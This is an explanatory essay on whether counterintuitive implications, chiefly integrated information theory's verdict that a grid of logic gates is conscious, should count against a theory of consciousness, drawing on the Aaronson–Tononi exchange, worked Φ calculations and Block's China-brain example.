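# Do counterintuitive verdicts count against a theory of consciousness?

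## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

One purpose of a theory of consciousness is to identify which physical systems have experiences. Some theories have implications that most people find hard to believe. The best-known example comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004. IIT implies that a large flat grid of simple logic gates, each wired to its nearest neighbours, is conscious. This holds even if the grid solves no problem, controls nothing and has every gate switched off. The theory's measure of consciousness also rises without limit as the grid gets bigger.

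The example comes from an exchange in May 2014. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that, according to IIT, simple circuits like the ones that correct errors on DVDs would be far more conscious than any human being. He took this to refute the theory, though he could have accepted that such circuits were slightly conscious. Tononi replied that he accepted this implication of his theory. He also held, as Aaronson reported in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, that even a plain square grid of XOR gates, which switch on when their inputs differ, has experiences.

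Researchers still disagree about this case. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, compare saying that such a grid is conscious to saying that it has a soul, since neither would have observable consequences. They report that some critics dismiss IIT because of these implications alone, while its proponents embrace them. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find the grid less damaging to IIT. They point out that, according to the theory, an inactive grid would experience only an empty expanse of space, with no sense of time. They acknowledge that it may still be counterintuitive to say the grid has any experience at all.

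Most people who hear of the grid immediately judge that it feels nothing. That reaction might be evidence that the theory is false, or it might only show how people tend to think about objects unlike themselves. This question matters beyond IIT because critics can raise the same kind of objection to other theories, and people hope to apply a theory of consciousness to cases where they have no settled opinion, such as fetuses, octopuses, brain-injured patients and AI systems.

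### Experience, and two problems about it

"Consciousness" here means experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Someone reading a page sees black letters on white, hears sounds in the room and feels time passing, and all of this is experience. Philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from intelligence, self-awareness and the ability to respond to things. The definition leaves open whether experience and intelligence can exist without each other. So the grid's lack of intelligence shows that it isn't conscious only to someone who already accepts that experience requires intelligence.

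The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "hard problem" for the question of why there is experience at all, such as why the activity of neurons comes with the taste of strawberries. Aaronson doubts that any scientific theory could answer it. He argues that, whatever the physical facts are, one can imagine a universe with the same facts in which nobody feels anything. He therefore sets IIT a more modest task, which he calls the "pretty hard problem", of saying which physical systems have experiences, based on their physical organisation. This problem faces both materialists, who think experience is nothing over and above physical processes, and dualists, who think it is something further. They could agree on its answer while disagreeing about the hard problem. Much of the science of consciousness already works on part of the pretty hard problem. Mudrik (2025) describes many current theories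 as trying to explain what separates the processes that come with conscious experience from those that do not.

Aaronson asks for a theory whose answers agree with common sense wherever common sense has an answer. By that standard, a theory on which the grid is conscious fails by definition. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Chalmers distinguished matching people's intuitions from being correct, and correctness is what matters here.

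IIT tries to solve the pretty hard problem by starting from experience and working towards the physical world. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues call this approach "consciousness-first". IIT's proponents list features that they believe every experience has: it exists for itself, it is this particular experience, it is a single whole with definite limits, and it has an inner structure. They then ask what a physical system would have to be like to support each feature. For instance, an experience that is one whole requires a system whose parts affect one another so that it cannot be divided without losing something. "Physical" in IIT means able to cause effects and to undergo them, as Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) explain in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*. Φ (phi), the theory's central quantity, measures how far a system's causal working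 exceeds that of its parts taken separately. Φ does not depend on what the system accomplishes for an outside observer, which gives the theory an unusual spread of verdicts. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that some very simple systems may have a little experience, that a heap of sand or a group of people has none of its own, and that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain.

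### Why no instrument can settle it

If we had a device that detected consciousness, we could point it at the grid. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, imagines such a "consciousness meter" to explain how research proceeds without one. He thinks nobody can build one, even in principle, because nobody can measure experience directly. Researchers observe speech, button presses and brain activity. To draw conclusions about experience from these, they need what Chalmers calls a bridging principle, an assumption they bring to the experiment rather than learn from it.

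The most common bridging principle is that people are conscious of what they report. If someone says "I see the table", researchers infer an experience of the table. Monkeys give no verbal reports, so experimenters train them to press bars and rely on the broader principle that information is conscious when the animal can use it directly to control its behaviour in many different ways. Chalmers sets out the reasoning in three steps. Researchers assume that consciousness goes together with this general availability of information, find by experiment that availability goes together with some process in the brain, and conclude that consciousness goes together with that process. The experiment supports only the second step. The first rests on judgements about what counts as a conscious process and on what each person knows of their own experience.

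Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* describes a typical laboratory task in which a shape flashes on a screen and another image quickly covers it. The participant presses one button to say whether the shape was a square or a diamond and another to say whether they saw it or guessed, and does this about two thousand times. If participants tend to be correct when they say they saw the shape, researchers infer that they perceived it consciously. If participants do better than chance on trials where they say they guessed, researchers infer that they perceived the shape unconsciously.

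Sceptics object that nobody can check such a procedure, because checking one method takes a second, independent method, and researchers regard introspective report as the only valid way of detecting consciousness. But Michel thinks scientists can calibrate their procedures successfully. Even if Michel is right, the task can't be given to the grid, because it needs a participant who can understand and answer a question, or at least an animal that experimenters can train.

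Medicine has a measure that looks closer to a meter, the perturbational complexity index. Barrett and colleagues describe how it scores the variety in the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Scores are reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest, and doctors have used the index to assess brain-injured patients. However, the evidence for the index is that it correctly sorts people whose state researchers already thought they knew from the usual bridging principles. That evidence doesn't show how to interpret a score from an object without a brain. Computing Φ for the grid can't settle whether the grid is conscious either, because inferring consciousness from Φ assumes the theory that the grid was supposed to test.

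### What an intuition is, and how much it might count for

An intuition is a judgement that seems true at once, without being inferred from a theory or a measurement. People are confident about whether a bag of crisps has feelings before they have thought of an argument, though they may offer reasons afterwards, such as that it has no brain. Aaronson used such reactions to test theories of consciousness. He wrote under his first post that if a theory implies that a bag of Cheetos is conscious and that human beings are not, he has no interest in what it implies about a fetus or a frog unless its advocates convince him that his prior understanding of consciousness was badly wrong.

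Three claims about such reactions are easy to confuse. The first is that an intuition is evidence, so a theory that contradicts it should lose some credibility, other things being equal. The second is that the intuition is strong evidence, so the theory should lose a lot of credibility and would need impressive successes elsewhere to make up for it. The third is that the intuition is decisive, so no success elsewhere could make up for contradicting it.

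A person can hold the first of these and reject the last. The philosopher Adam Pautz, whose remarks the journalist John Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, agreed that IIT makes weird predictions. But he suggested that if a theory fits the data and is more elegant than the alternatives, maybe people should accept it along with its weirdness, as they have with some of the best theories in physics.

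The positions of the two main opponents, Aaronson and Tononi, are harder to classify. In the Cheetos passage, Aaronson allows that advocates of a strange theory could win, though with difficulty. In his second post he rules this out, writing that a definition that gets the plain cases wrong is "certainly talking about something else". Tononi, in a reply quoted in that post, says that facts about consciousness and the brain, "and not intuitions, should be its primary test". The word "primary" leaves room for other tests.

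Aaronson gives intuitions so much weight mainly because experiments cannot measure consciousness. That makes agreement with common sense on clear cases, he argues, "basically the only test available to us". This is a serious argument, but without a meter, nobody has ever been able to check an intuition about a grid against the truth about the grid, so intuition could be poor evidence even if it is the only evidence available.

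### Judging that something is conscious, and judging that it is not

The intuition about the grid is negative because it denies that something is conscious, whereas judgements that other people or dogs are conscious are positive. There is reason to think that the two kinds differ in reliability.

When people judge that something else is conscious, they start from the one case they know directly, their own, and extend the judgement to things that resemble them. Tononi and Koch (2015) observe that people usually grant consciousness to those who can tell them what they feel, or who look and behave more or less as they do. People are less confident about infants and patients with severe brain injuries, who cannot describe their experiences. Someone who judges that a dog is in pain has a good deal of evidence, including its cries, its behaviour and a nervous system much like a human one.

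The judgement that a grid feels nothing rests on the absence of all these signs. Their absence is informative only if the grid would show them if it were conscious. A dog in pain would probably yelp or limp, but a grid that experienced empty space would have no way to show it, so we should expect no signs whether or not it has the experience. If experience required a brain, or behaviour of some complexity, the lack of these would count heavily against the grid being conscious. But that requirement is already a theoretical claim and needs its own support.

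Adam McKenty, commenting on Aaronson's second post, illustrated the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose people could feel heat in only one object, an electric kettle. They would notice that it gets hot when someone plugs it in and switches it on, and they would correctly guess that a slow cooker can get hot too. But they would wrongly conclude that a frying pan cannot, because it has no plug. They would have mistaken features of their single example for requirements of heat. McKenty's point was that their confidence is no guide to whether only kettle-like things can get hot. McKenty did not claim that people are wrong about grids.

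Aaronson agreed with the point but drew the comparison differently. He replied that heat should be compared with the correlates of consciousness, "whether intelligence or whatever else", which people can observe in many systems. His reply works if these correlates remain a good guide to consciousness in systems very unlike animals. Proponents of IIT deny that they do, as their verdict on the brain simulation shows.

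Some judgements that something is not conscious are less open to doubt than the one about the grid. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic, unlike a rock or a grid, can later report remembering nothing. But another of Aaronson's readers pointed out that a patient who had been conscious and had formed no memories would report the same thing.

The Cheetos test imagines a theory that makes two errors, by counting a bag of Cheetos as conscious and human beings as not conscious. A theory that denied experience to waking people would contradict the best-supported judgements anyone has. The objection about the grid is different, because IIT's proponents count both waking people and the grid as conscious. Anyone who rejects IIT because of the grid is relying on the judgement that an object very unlike a human being is not conscious.

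Philosophers and scientists hold four main views on what to do with such a judgement. Aaronson holds that obvious cases, including obvious cases of things that are not conscious, help to fix what "consciousness" means, so a theory that gets them wrong has failed. Tononi holds that a theory may overrule intuition if it starts from the essential features of experience and accounts for the established facts about the brain. Those who favour reflective equilibrium revise general principles and judgements about cases in light of each other until they fit. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that every well-developed theory of consciousness conflicts with common sense somewhere, so a bizarre verdict is not in itself a reason to prefer one theory to another.

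## How a grid of logic gates comes out as conscious

The grid comes out as conscious because of how IIT measures integration. The easiest version of the measure to follow is the one Aaronson simplified for computer scientists in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. It differs from the current definition of Φ, but it shows how a very simple device can get a very high score.

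### Cutting a system in two

Suppose a system has n variables, each holding one of a fixed set of values. At every step, a rule computes each variable's next value from the current values of all the variables. We can measure how integrated the system is by dividing the variables into two parts, A and B, and working out how much each part depends on the other.

To measure how much B depends on A, we hold B's variables at their present values and let A's variables take every possible value with equal probability. We then apply the rule once and look at B's new values. If they are the same whatever values A's variables take, B doesn't depend on A. If they vary, the amount of variation, in bits, measures the dependence. Two equally likely outcomes make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and eleven make log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. Aaronson calls this quantity the effective information from A to B. We then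 calculate the effective information from B to A in the same way and add the two figures.

A system is only as integrated as it is at its weakest point, so Φ should come from the cut across which the parts depend on each other least. But the cut with the smallest sum will often be one that separates a single variable from the rest, because one variable can't carry much information in either direction, however well integrated the system is. Tononi's early remedy was to divide each sum by the number of variables in the smaller part and choose the cut with the lowest result. Φ is then the undivided sum for that cut.

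### A worked example

Aaronson's own example is large and abstract, but it works just as well with four variables. Let each be a whole number from 0 to 10, with arithmetic that wraps round at 11 as a clock's wraps round at 12, so that 7 + 6 = 2. If the present values are a, b, c and d, the rule is:

- variables 1 and 2 both become a + b + c + d
- variables 3 and 4 both become a + 2b + 4c + 8d

We cut the system into {1,2} and {3,4}. If we hold c and d fixed and let a and b vary, variables 3 and 4 both become a + 2b plus a constant, which is equally likely to be any of the eleven numbers. Variable 4 always matches variable 3, so together they give only log₂ 11 bits. In the other direction, variables 1 and 2 both become c + d plus a constant, which gives another log₂ 11 bits. The sum is about 6.9 bits.

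There are six other ways to cut the system, and all of them do worse once the sum is divided by the size of the smaller part:

| Cut | Sum of both directions (bits) | Size of smaller part | Sum divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 6.9 | 2 | 3.5 |
| {1,3} and {2,4}, or {1,4} and {2,3} | 13.8 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Any one variable and the other three | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 |

The first cut has the lowest figure in the last column, so Φ is about 6.9 bits. Four variables with eleven possible values each can hold 13.8 bits, so Φ is half the system's capacity.

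The same construction works for larger systems. Aaronson finds that Φ = (n/2) log₂ p for n variables that each take one of p values, where p is a prime sufficiently larger than n. The rule multiplies the variables by a version of a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows consist of successive powers of 1, 2, 3 and so on. This amounts to evaluating a polynomial at a series of points, and it makes every part of the output depend on every part of the input as strongly as possible.

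Engineers use polynomials in error-correcting codes for this reason. The Reed-Solomon code on CDs and DVDs spreads each piece of data so widely that a player can recover what a scratch has destroyed. Aaronson argued that such a code needs a great deal of integration but nothing anyone would call intelligence. With 10¹⁴ variables, the formula gives a Φ of more than two quadrillion bits, which he thought would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain. But he gave no figure for the brain, and nobody has calculated one.

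Aaronson had first tried an ordinary Vandermonde matrix, in which every row is different. All the cuts then tied, and Tononi's definition allowed Φ to be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. Aaronson broke the tie by using only half of the rows and repeating each one, as in the example above. This halved the dependence between the two sides, so he had to make the system less integrated to give it a definite high score. He suspected that the definition was fragile, though he allowed that some adjustment might repair it.

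### From a matrix to a network of wires

A matrix is a mathematical object, but IIT is about physical systems. Aaronson considered the objection that a real circuit would need many logic gates, each wired to only a few others, to do the multiplication. Φ might be small if integration were measured among the gates themselves.

His answer was that a network can be highly integrated even if each gate has very few wires. He had in mind expander graphs. One can be built from two rows of gates, with wires running from the left row to the right. The network is an expander if any group of gates on the left has wires to a group on the right that is larger by some fixed proportion, until the right-hand row runs out. If the proportion is one half, any 100 gates on the left reach at least 150 on the right. Three wires per gate can be enough for this. Any cut that divides such a network into two large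 parts crosses many wires.

Low-density parity-check codes, another family of error-correcting codes, rely on the same idea. Aaronson acknowledged that designing a circuit of this kind with a provably large Φ would take some work, but he felt safe asserting that someone could do it. His case for expanders was therefore less complete than his calculation for the matrix.

One of Aaronson's readers objected that a large expander might be impossible to build because the wires would not fit. Aaronson agreed that this was a real difficulty but pointed out that the brain has it too. The brain's processing happens mostly in the grey matter near its surface, while the white matter inside consists largely of connections. Any limit that geometry puts on Φ in an artificial network should apply to the brain as well.

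He also recalled that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that highly integrated functions could not be computationally simple. Valiant then refuted his own conjecture by discovering highly integrated networks whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so integration is easier to achieve than it seems.

### A plain square grid is enough

Tononi pointed out that a plain square grid of XOR gates is enough, so the network need not be an expander. XOR gates suit the purpose well because changing any one input always changes the output, whereas an AND gate's output stays the same when one input changes if another is off.

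Counting wires gives a rough estimate of the grid's Φ. A square grid of a million gates has 1,000 gates along each side, so a cut down the middle severs about 1,000 connections. Each connection can carry only about one bit in each direction, so Φ is on the order of 1,000. Aaronson estimates that the Φ of a square grid grows as the square root of the number of gates. If the same million gates stood in a single line, a cut would sever one connection, and Φ would stay at about the same small value even if the line grew longer. In an expander with the same number of gates, Φ could be on the order of a million.

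The grid is therefore much less integrated than an expander of the same size. Its Φ also shrinks as a share of the information it holds, from about a thousandth for a million gates to about a millionth for a trillion. But Φ still grows with the grid, so on this definition a big enough grid will exceed any fixed score, including a brain's.

Tononi has not changed his mind since. In *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, an overview of the theory, Tononi and Boly (2025) do not dispute Aaronson's demonstration that large grids could have high Φ. They add that a 2008 paper on IIT had already pointed this out. But they reject his intuition that grids cannot be conscious.

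### What later versions of the theory change

When Aaronson wrote his post, there were several competing definitions of Φ, and he did not use the newest, version 3.0. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presented another version, which uses two quantities where Φ once served alone. The first, system integrated information, measures how much the present state of the whole specifies about its own past and future beyond what the parts specify. Barrett and colleagues explain that a set of units is conscious only if it scores higher on this measure than every other set that overlaps it. The second quantity, still written Φ, now represents only the amount of consciousness, and is the sum of the integrated information in all the causal relationships within the highest-scoring set.

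This makes the figure of 1,000 for a million gates obsolete. According to Tononi and Boly, the new Φ can grow double-exponentially with the number of units. Ten on-off units can specify at most 1,023 causes and effects, but the upper limit on the relations among these is a number with 308 digits. A grid falls short of such limits because groups of gates that don't touch add nothing of their own. In a square of four gates, for instance, all 15 possible groups count except the two diagonal pairs. Even so, Barrett and colleagues confirm that Φ rises without limit as a grid gets larger.

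The new rules also raise a question about size that the old calculation did not. A sheet of a million gates would have a single experience only if no smaller patch had more system integrated information than the whole. Tononi and Boly observe that this test is harder for larger systems to pass, though they say that wiring a system as a dense lattice helps.

Other changes are more relevant to Aaronson's examples. His matrix system takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and stops. Later versions of IIT assign zero integrated information to any system in which signals travel only one way, because a conscious system must act on itself. Tononi and Koch list feed-forward networks among the things that are not conscious. Aaronson replied that the process could be repeated, using each output as the next input, and he expected this to leave the integration unchanged. This works if the results overwrite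 the same physical variables, since each half of the system then keeps acting on the other. It wouldn't work for a row of separate circuits that each pass their result to the next. The grid doesn't have this problem, because neighbouring gates act on each other.

A second restriction is that IIT applies to hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a program's logic may be highly integrated while the machine running it is not. Tononi and Boly go further and argue that an ordinary computer breaks up into many small modules with trivial amounts of Φ, whatever it is simulating. That undermines part of Aaronson's case. He suggested that existing computers could easily accommodate a system of 10¹⁴ variables, but a computer that stores the numbers and multiplies them in sequence lacks the causal structure of the matrix. Similarly, a DVD player would have a high Φ only if its chip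 were physically wired in the right way, and under IIT the grid would be conscious only if someone built it out of gates.

Even then, no one could calculate the grid's Φ directly. The number of subsystems and cuts to check grows exponentially with the number of units, so the typical worked example in IIT has only three to six on-off units (Albantakis 2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*). Results about large grids come from reasoning about their regular structure. A deeper problem, which Barrett and colleagues identify, is that Φ has no well-defined value for real physical systems. The calculation requires a choice of units, such as atoms, transistors or whole gates, and the rule is to use whichever units give the highest Φ. For some choices, the system's future depends on its past as well as its present state, and the formulas then give no definite answer. So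 the verdict strictly applies only to an idealised grid whose gates have no inner parts. The same problem prevents anyone from calculating Φ for a brain, so it is no special reason to dismiss the grid example.

In the 2025 overview, Tononi and Boly also hold that the elementary units of a conscious system can't be completely deterministic. Read strictly, this would exclude a grid of perfectly reliable XOR gates. But real gates sometimes fail, and Tononi and Boly don't use the requirement to avoid the conclusion that the grid is conscious.

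Tononi's group has made grids more central to the theory. Albantakis describes them as IIT's model of how space comes to feel extended. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) compared a grid-like network with one that lacked sideways connections. Both could represent where a stimulus was and direct the eye towards it, but by IIT's analysis only the grid could account for the experience of space. Under IIT, a change in how the units act on one another can change the experience even if the network's behaviour stays the same.

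Later work has also complicated Aaronson's contrast between the grid and the line. Barrett and colleagues report that IIT now associates the feeling that time flows with a directed chain of units, in which influence runs one way along a line. Albantakis describes the structures responsible for this feeling as parts of a larger whole, so it doesn't follow that an isolated chain would feel anything. But the early calculation suggested that a one-dimensional arrangement is irrelevant to experience, and IIT no longer implies that.

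### What "ten times more conscious" could mean

Aaronson's original complaint was about how much consciousness the grid would have. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), he asked whether a large XOR grid would be as far above humans in consciousness as humans are above bacteria.

Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, argues that such comparisons have no clear meaning. If a grid's Φ is ten times that of someone's brain, IIT implies that the grid has ten times as much consciousness as that person has when fully awake. Pautz says he cannot evaluate this claim, because the theory's proponents have not explained what the grid has ten times as much of. He does not object that the claim is false or hard to believe.

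He considers four possible meanings. The first two are the number of experiences and their intensity, as when turning up a radio makes the experience of the sound more intense. He is sure that IIT's proponents mean neither. The third is the amount of information an experience represents, but even the experience of a blank wall rules out infinitely many alternatives, so this wouldn't distinguish one experience from another. The fourth is how much of the experience the subject can use in thought, which is low in someone who has just woken up. But the grid can't use any of its experience in thought, and IIT still gives it a high score.

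Pautz also anticipates the reply that people can't grasp other amounts of consciousness because they know only their own. He thinks this misses the point, since a proponent could still say which of the possible meanings they intend.

Tononi and Boly describe the quantity as the "degree of intrinsic existence", which leaves open what having more of it would be like. Their definition of Φ suggests a more concrete reading. If Φ adds up the distinctions and relations within an experience, a larger grid might experience a blank expanse with more distinguishable places in it. That would make the comparison with humans intelligible but much less dramatic, since few people would describe someone looking at a bigger blank wall as more conscious.

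Barrett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that a huge grid would not be a superhuman mind. They grant that IIT officially treats Φ as the quantity of consciousness but find it unclear what aspect of experience Φ captures. They propose describing a system's overall state by at least three measures: its average Φ over time, how much the contents of its experience change, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid would score high on the first, zero on the second and as low as possible on the third. It would have one experience when someone assembled it, and nothing new would follow while it stayed inactive.

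## The view that obvious cases test the theory

Aaronson and Tononi agree that IIT counts the grid as conscious, but disagree about whether this is a reason to reject the theory. According to Aaronson, Tononi defended it by saying that people once found it equally obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that the comparison assumes a more mature science than we have. Once researchers share a scientific definition of something, they can use it to correct their intuitions, but he thinks consciousness researchers are still trying to agree on what the word means.

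### How clear cases fix the meaning of a word

The argument starts from the lack of any independent measure of consciousness to check a theory against. Aaronson argues that people begin mainly with paradigm cases, examples so clear that they help show what "consciousness" means. If a theory gets these wrong, the quantity it describes may still be interesting, but it can't be the one people were asking about.

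His main illustration comes from calculus. Roughly, a function is continuous if someone can draw its graph without lifting the pen. The function x² is continuous because its graph is a smooth curve. The floor function, which rounds every number down to a whole number, is discontinuous because its graph jumps at each whole number. Mathematicians talked about continuity for centuries before anyone defined it precisely. Suppose someone now proposes a new definition, according to which the floor function is continuous and x² is discontinuous at 17.5 and 42. Everyone would conclude that the definition was bad, rather than that they had been wrong about x², because a definition of continuity was supposed to capture what x² has and the floor function lacks.

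The accepted definition also has surprising consequences, but only for stranger functions. The function sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 ever faster as x approaches zero, so it has a discontinuity there. Multiplying it by x makes the swings shrink to zero as x does, so x sin(1/x) is continuous. Most people have no firm opinion about such functions beforehand, so they can rely on the definition.

Aaronson extends this point from mathematics to empirical science. He imagines an inventor whose thermometer shows boiling water as colder than ice, and who claims to have discovered what temperature really is. People would replace the thermometer, because they use boiling water and ice to calibrate the instrument and already know which is hotter. He says that by heat we mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice does, and that many similar comparisons help to fix the meaning. Physicists later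 explained heat as the motion of molecules, which nobody could have discovered by touch alone. In Aaronson's view, this counted as an account of heat partly because it gave the right answer about boiling water and ice. Otherwise it would have described a different quantity, which physicists should have given another name. Thermometers did eventually correct people's sensations of hot and cold, but their readings matched those sensations in the plainest cases.

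Aaronson's clear cases of consciousness include the reader (except under anaesthesia), most other people and many animals, though he thinks animals are probably less conscious than humans. His clear cases of non-conscious things are a rock, a wall, a Reed-Solomon code and Microsoft Word. Fetuses, coma patients, fish and hypothetical AI systems are his equivalents of x sin(1/x). People are unsure or disagree about these, so a theory could give a surprising answer without contradicting what anyone meant by "conscious". He allows a possible exception in the case of Microsoft Word, since a program written inside it might conceivably be conscious if it passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to be mistaken for a person.

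Agreement on the clear cases is only a minimum requirement. In a comment under his first post, Aaronson imagined an improved measure, Φ′, that gave tiny values to livers and existing computers, large values to human brains, and somewhat smaller ones to the brains of chimpanzees and dolphins. He also supposed that years of trying had failed to produce anything with a high Φ′ that didn't look and act like a brain. In that case, he said, he couldn't rule out that Φ′ measured what he meant by consciousness, and he would want to know its value for a fetus. But two measures could both pass this test and still disagree about fetuses, and we couldn't tell from the clear cases which was right. In his 2019 talk, Aaronson named logic and simplicity as further tests a theory must pass.

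Aaronson also applied this method to proposals other than IIT. In a comment on the first post, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that a system is more conscious the more layers of self-reflection it has, with higher processes monitoring lower ones. Aaronson replied that he could easily write a program that simulated itself simulating itself, to more levels than any human has managed. He added that even Quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it into shorter lists, might qualify. Another reader, Arko Bose, proposed that conscious systems tend to reduce the entropy, or disorder, of the information they store. Aaronson pointed out that a program that fills a hard disk with zeros does this very well.

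Such counterexamples are easy to find, which is also a reason to doubt the method. A reader called Dániel argued that the everyday notion of consciousness is a hodgepodge, so any tidy definition will differ from it somewhere, and a critic only has to find where. Aaronson granted, in reply to a similar worry, that the pretty hard problem may have no solution much simpler than giving each system a Turing test. If Dániel is right, testing theories against clear cases will eliminate every simple theory, even if one of them is true.

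### A nation that imitates a brain

Philosophers used apparently clear cases against theories of mind long before IIT existed. The best-known example comes from Ned Block's "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978). Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to result from injury, to cause distress and to make people cry out or pull away. If so, anything with states that play the same roles can feel pain, whatever it is made of.

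Pautz and Stoljar describe Block's example in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on his work. The Chinese government decides to create a human mind for an hour and gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio that connects them to one another and to an artificial body. With the right connections, the citizens take the place of a brain, and the whole system is functionally equivalent to a particular human being. Functionalism about experience implies that the system has all the experiences that person would have. Block thought there was at least an initial doubt about whether it had any.

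Block wrote that we are justified in rejecting functionalism "if there is no reason to disregard this intuition". Phillips's (2020) review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* shows how much this condition mattered to him. Block described appeals to this kind of intuition as notoriously fallible and said that his example was not an overwhelmingly powerful argument. He thought it carried weight only if there was also a positive argument against functionalism and no "minimally decent argument" for functionalism. He expected such intuitions to fade once people had a well-supported theory that contradicted them.

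Block's paper also gives an example of a good reason to disregard an intuition. We know that we have brains and that we have experiences, so we can set aside any doubt that a lump of neurons can feel. We have no comparable knowledge about a nation with radios or a grid of logic gates.

In a second example from the same paper, Block imagined intelligent aliens, much smaller than elementary particles, who build tiny spacecraft that behave just like the elements of our region of space. A human traveller visits their part of the universe and, by eating and breathing, gradually comes to be made largely of these craft. Block thought the traveller would go on having experiences, because the traveller's physiology would work exactly as before. This suggests that his doubt about the nation of China was not simply that it is made of people. The nation need not have any mechanisms like ours, physiological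 or psychological, and he offered this as a theoretical reason to trust the intuition about it.

Phillips doubts that this reason singles out biology. Block argued that nothing in currently conceivable psychology explains experience, so even a system that matched human psychology in every detail might lack it. A critic with a different intuition about the traveller could say the same about physiology, since nobody understands why a pattern of neural firing should feel like anything either. Functionalists can also deny the original intuition. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) do so for belief and intelligence in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, and attribute the intuition to the system's enormous size.

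Block's position has since become less settled. Pautz and Stoljar report that in one of his replies to the essays he asserts that the nation would have no experience, because it lacks the biological mechanisms that produce experience in us. In another reply, he doubts that anyone has any idea how to find out. Even where he is confident, he now relies on a biological theory that he thinks neuroscientific evidence supports, rather than on people's intuitions about the example.

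Block used his example more cautiously than Aaronson used the grid. He treated the intuition as evidence, which a good theory could outweigh, and he didn't argue that a theory contradicting it must be about something other than experience.

His example also creates a difficulty for Aaronson, because it fits two of Aaronson's categories. In the first post, Aaronson counts it as a clear case that a room full of people has no consciousness beyond that of the individuals in it. By that standard, the nation of China is clearly not conscious. But it would also pass the Turing test, and Aaronson treats artificial systems that can do this as hard cases. Whether the answer seems obvious may therefore depend on whether we think of the nation as a crowd or as an artificial brain. If clear cases fix the meaning of "conscious", we need to know which description to use, and the examples don't settle that.

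### Four versions of the problem, and a bag of potato chips

In a comment on Aaronson's first post, Chalmers questioned what a theory of consciousness should try to achieve. He distinguished a theory that matches our intuitions from one that is correct, and a theory that says only whether each system is conscious from one that specifies which experiences it has. Together, these distinctions give four versions of the pretty hard problem. Chalmers thought the most important was the most ambitious, which is to find a correct theory of which states of consciousness, if any, go with each physical system.

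By that standard, he considered IIT a partial answer, because Φ measures only a degree of consciousness. A system with only visual experiences and one with only auditory experiences could have the same Φ. IIT's proponents do try to say more, as in their account of how grids produce the experience of space. In his talk, Aaronson asked what would be left for a theory to get right if it got the obvious cases wrong. A theory that specifies experiences in detail could still get a great deal right, such as why orange looks more like red than like green.

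Chalmers agreed with Aaronson that if intuitions about particular systems were our only guide to the facts, we should lose confidence in a theory that contradicted them. But he thought there might be other guides, including introspection and the simplicity or elegance of a theory's principles.

Another reader, Alex Mennen, objected that a theory can be correct only if the word "consciousness" refers to something definite. He suggested aiming instead for a theory that predicts what our intuitions would be if we understood a system in detail and had thought hard enough about what we mean by the word. This standard still relies on intuition, but it makes a first reaction to the grid provisional. After studying how the grid works and how IIT explains the experience of a blank wall, people might change their minds, or they might become more certain that the grid feels nothing.

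Aaronson agreed with Mennen that the problem was how anyone could verify a theory with absurd consequences. He asked Chalmers to imagine a theory on which a bag of potato chips is more conscious than either of them. If the world's thousand wisest people assured him that someone had shown this theory to be correct, he would conclude that they meant something else by "consciousness". He would ask them to stop using the word and explain in other terms what they had discovered about the bag.

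He distinguished this from relativity, which implies that a clock on a fast spaceship runs slow. That contradicts common sense, but only in conditions far from everyday life, and physicists can test it. He couldn't imagine a discovery showing both that bags of chips have some property and that this property is what he had always meant by consciousness.

Peli Grietzer, another reader, then described one. Suppose a simple theory implies that a certain pattern of neural activity is the experience of smelling roses. Researchers attach electrodes to people who are smelling roses and find exactly that pattern. The theory does equally well with other experiences, but it also assigns conscious states to bags of potato chips. Its success with people would be a reason to think it was about experience in the ordinary sense, because it would correctly identify the experiences people report. That success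 would also give some support to what the theory implies about the chips, since the same simple principles apply to them.

Aaronson called this a very good example. He agreed that such a theory would provide evidence that potato-chip bags were conscious, and joked that it would also let us work out what they were thinking about. But he doubted anyone could produce one. To calculate whether a physical system is thinking about a rose, researchers would need a mathematical description of the concept of a rose, and it wasn't clear how to get one without referring to the brain state they wanted to interpret. He thought even a theory of thinking about the number 17 was probably too much to ask, because the brain represents such things so messily.

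Grietzer answered that similar reasoning would make physics impossible. Physics has no mathematical description of Johnny throwing a ball into a hoop, but its laws still apply to the throw. Researchers could start with a theory that accounts for the known similarities and differences between experiences. They could then predict what people will report when drugs or direct manipulation change their brain activity, and look for simpler and more general laws behind the results. Those laws might have implications for potato chips even if nobody had studied them.

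Aaronson's concession that Grietzer's theory would be evidence matters more than his doubts about whether such a theory is possible. If the meaning of "conscious" excluded bags of chips, no experiment could provide evidence that they are conscious, just as no survey could find a married bachelor. His concession therefore makes the judgement about the chips a very firmly held belief that could be false. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in his second post that a definition which fails on the clear cases must be about something else.

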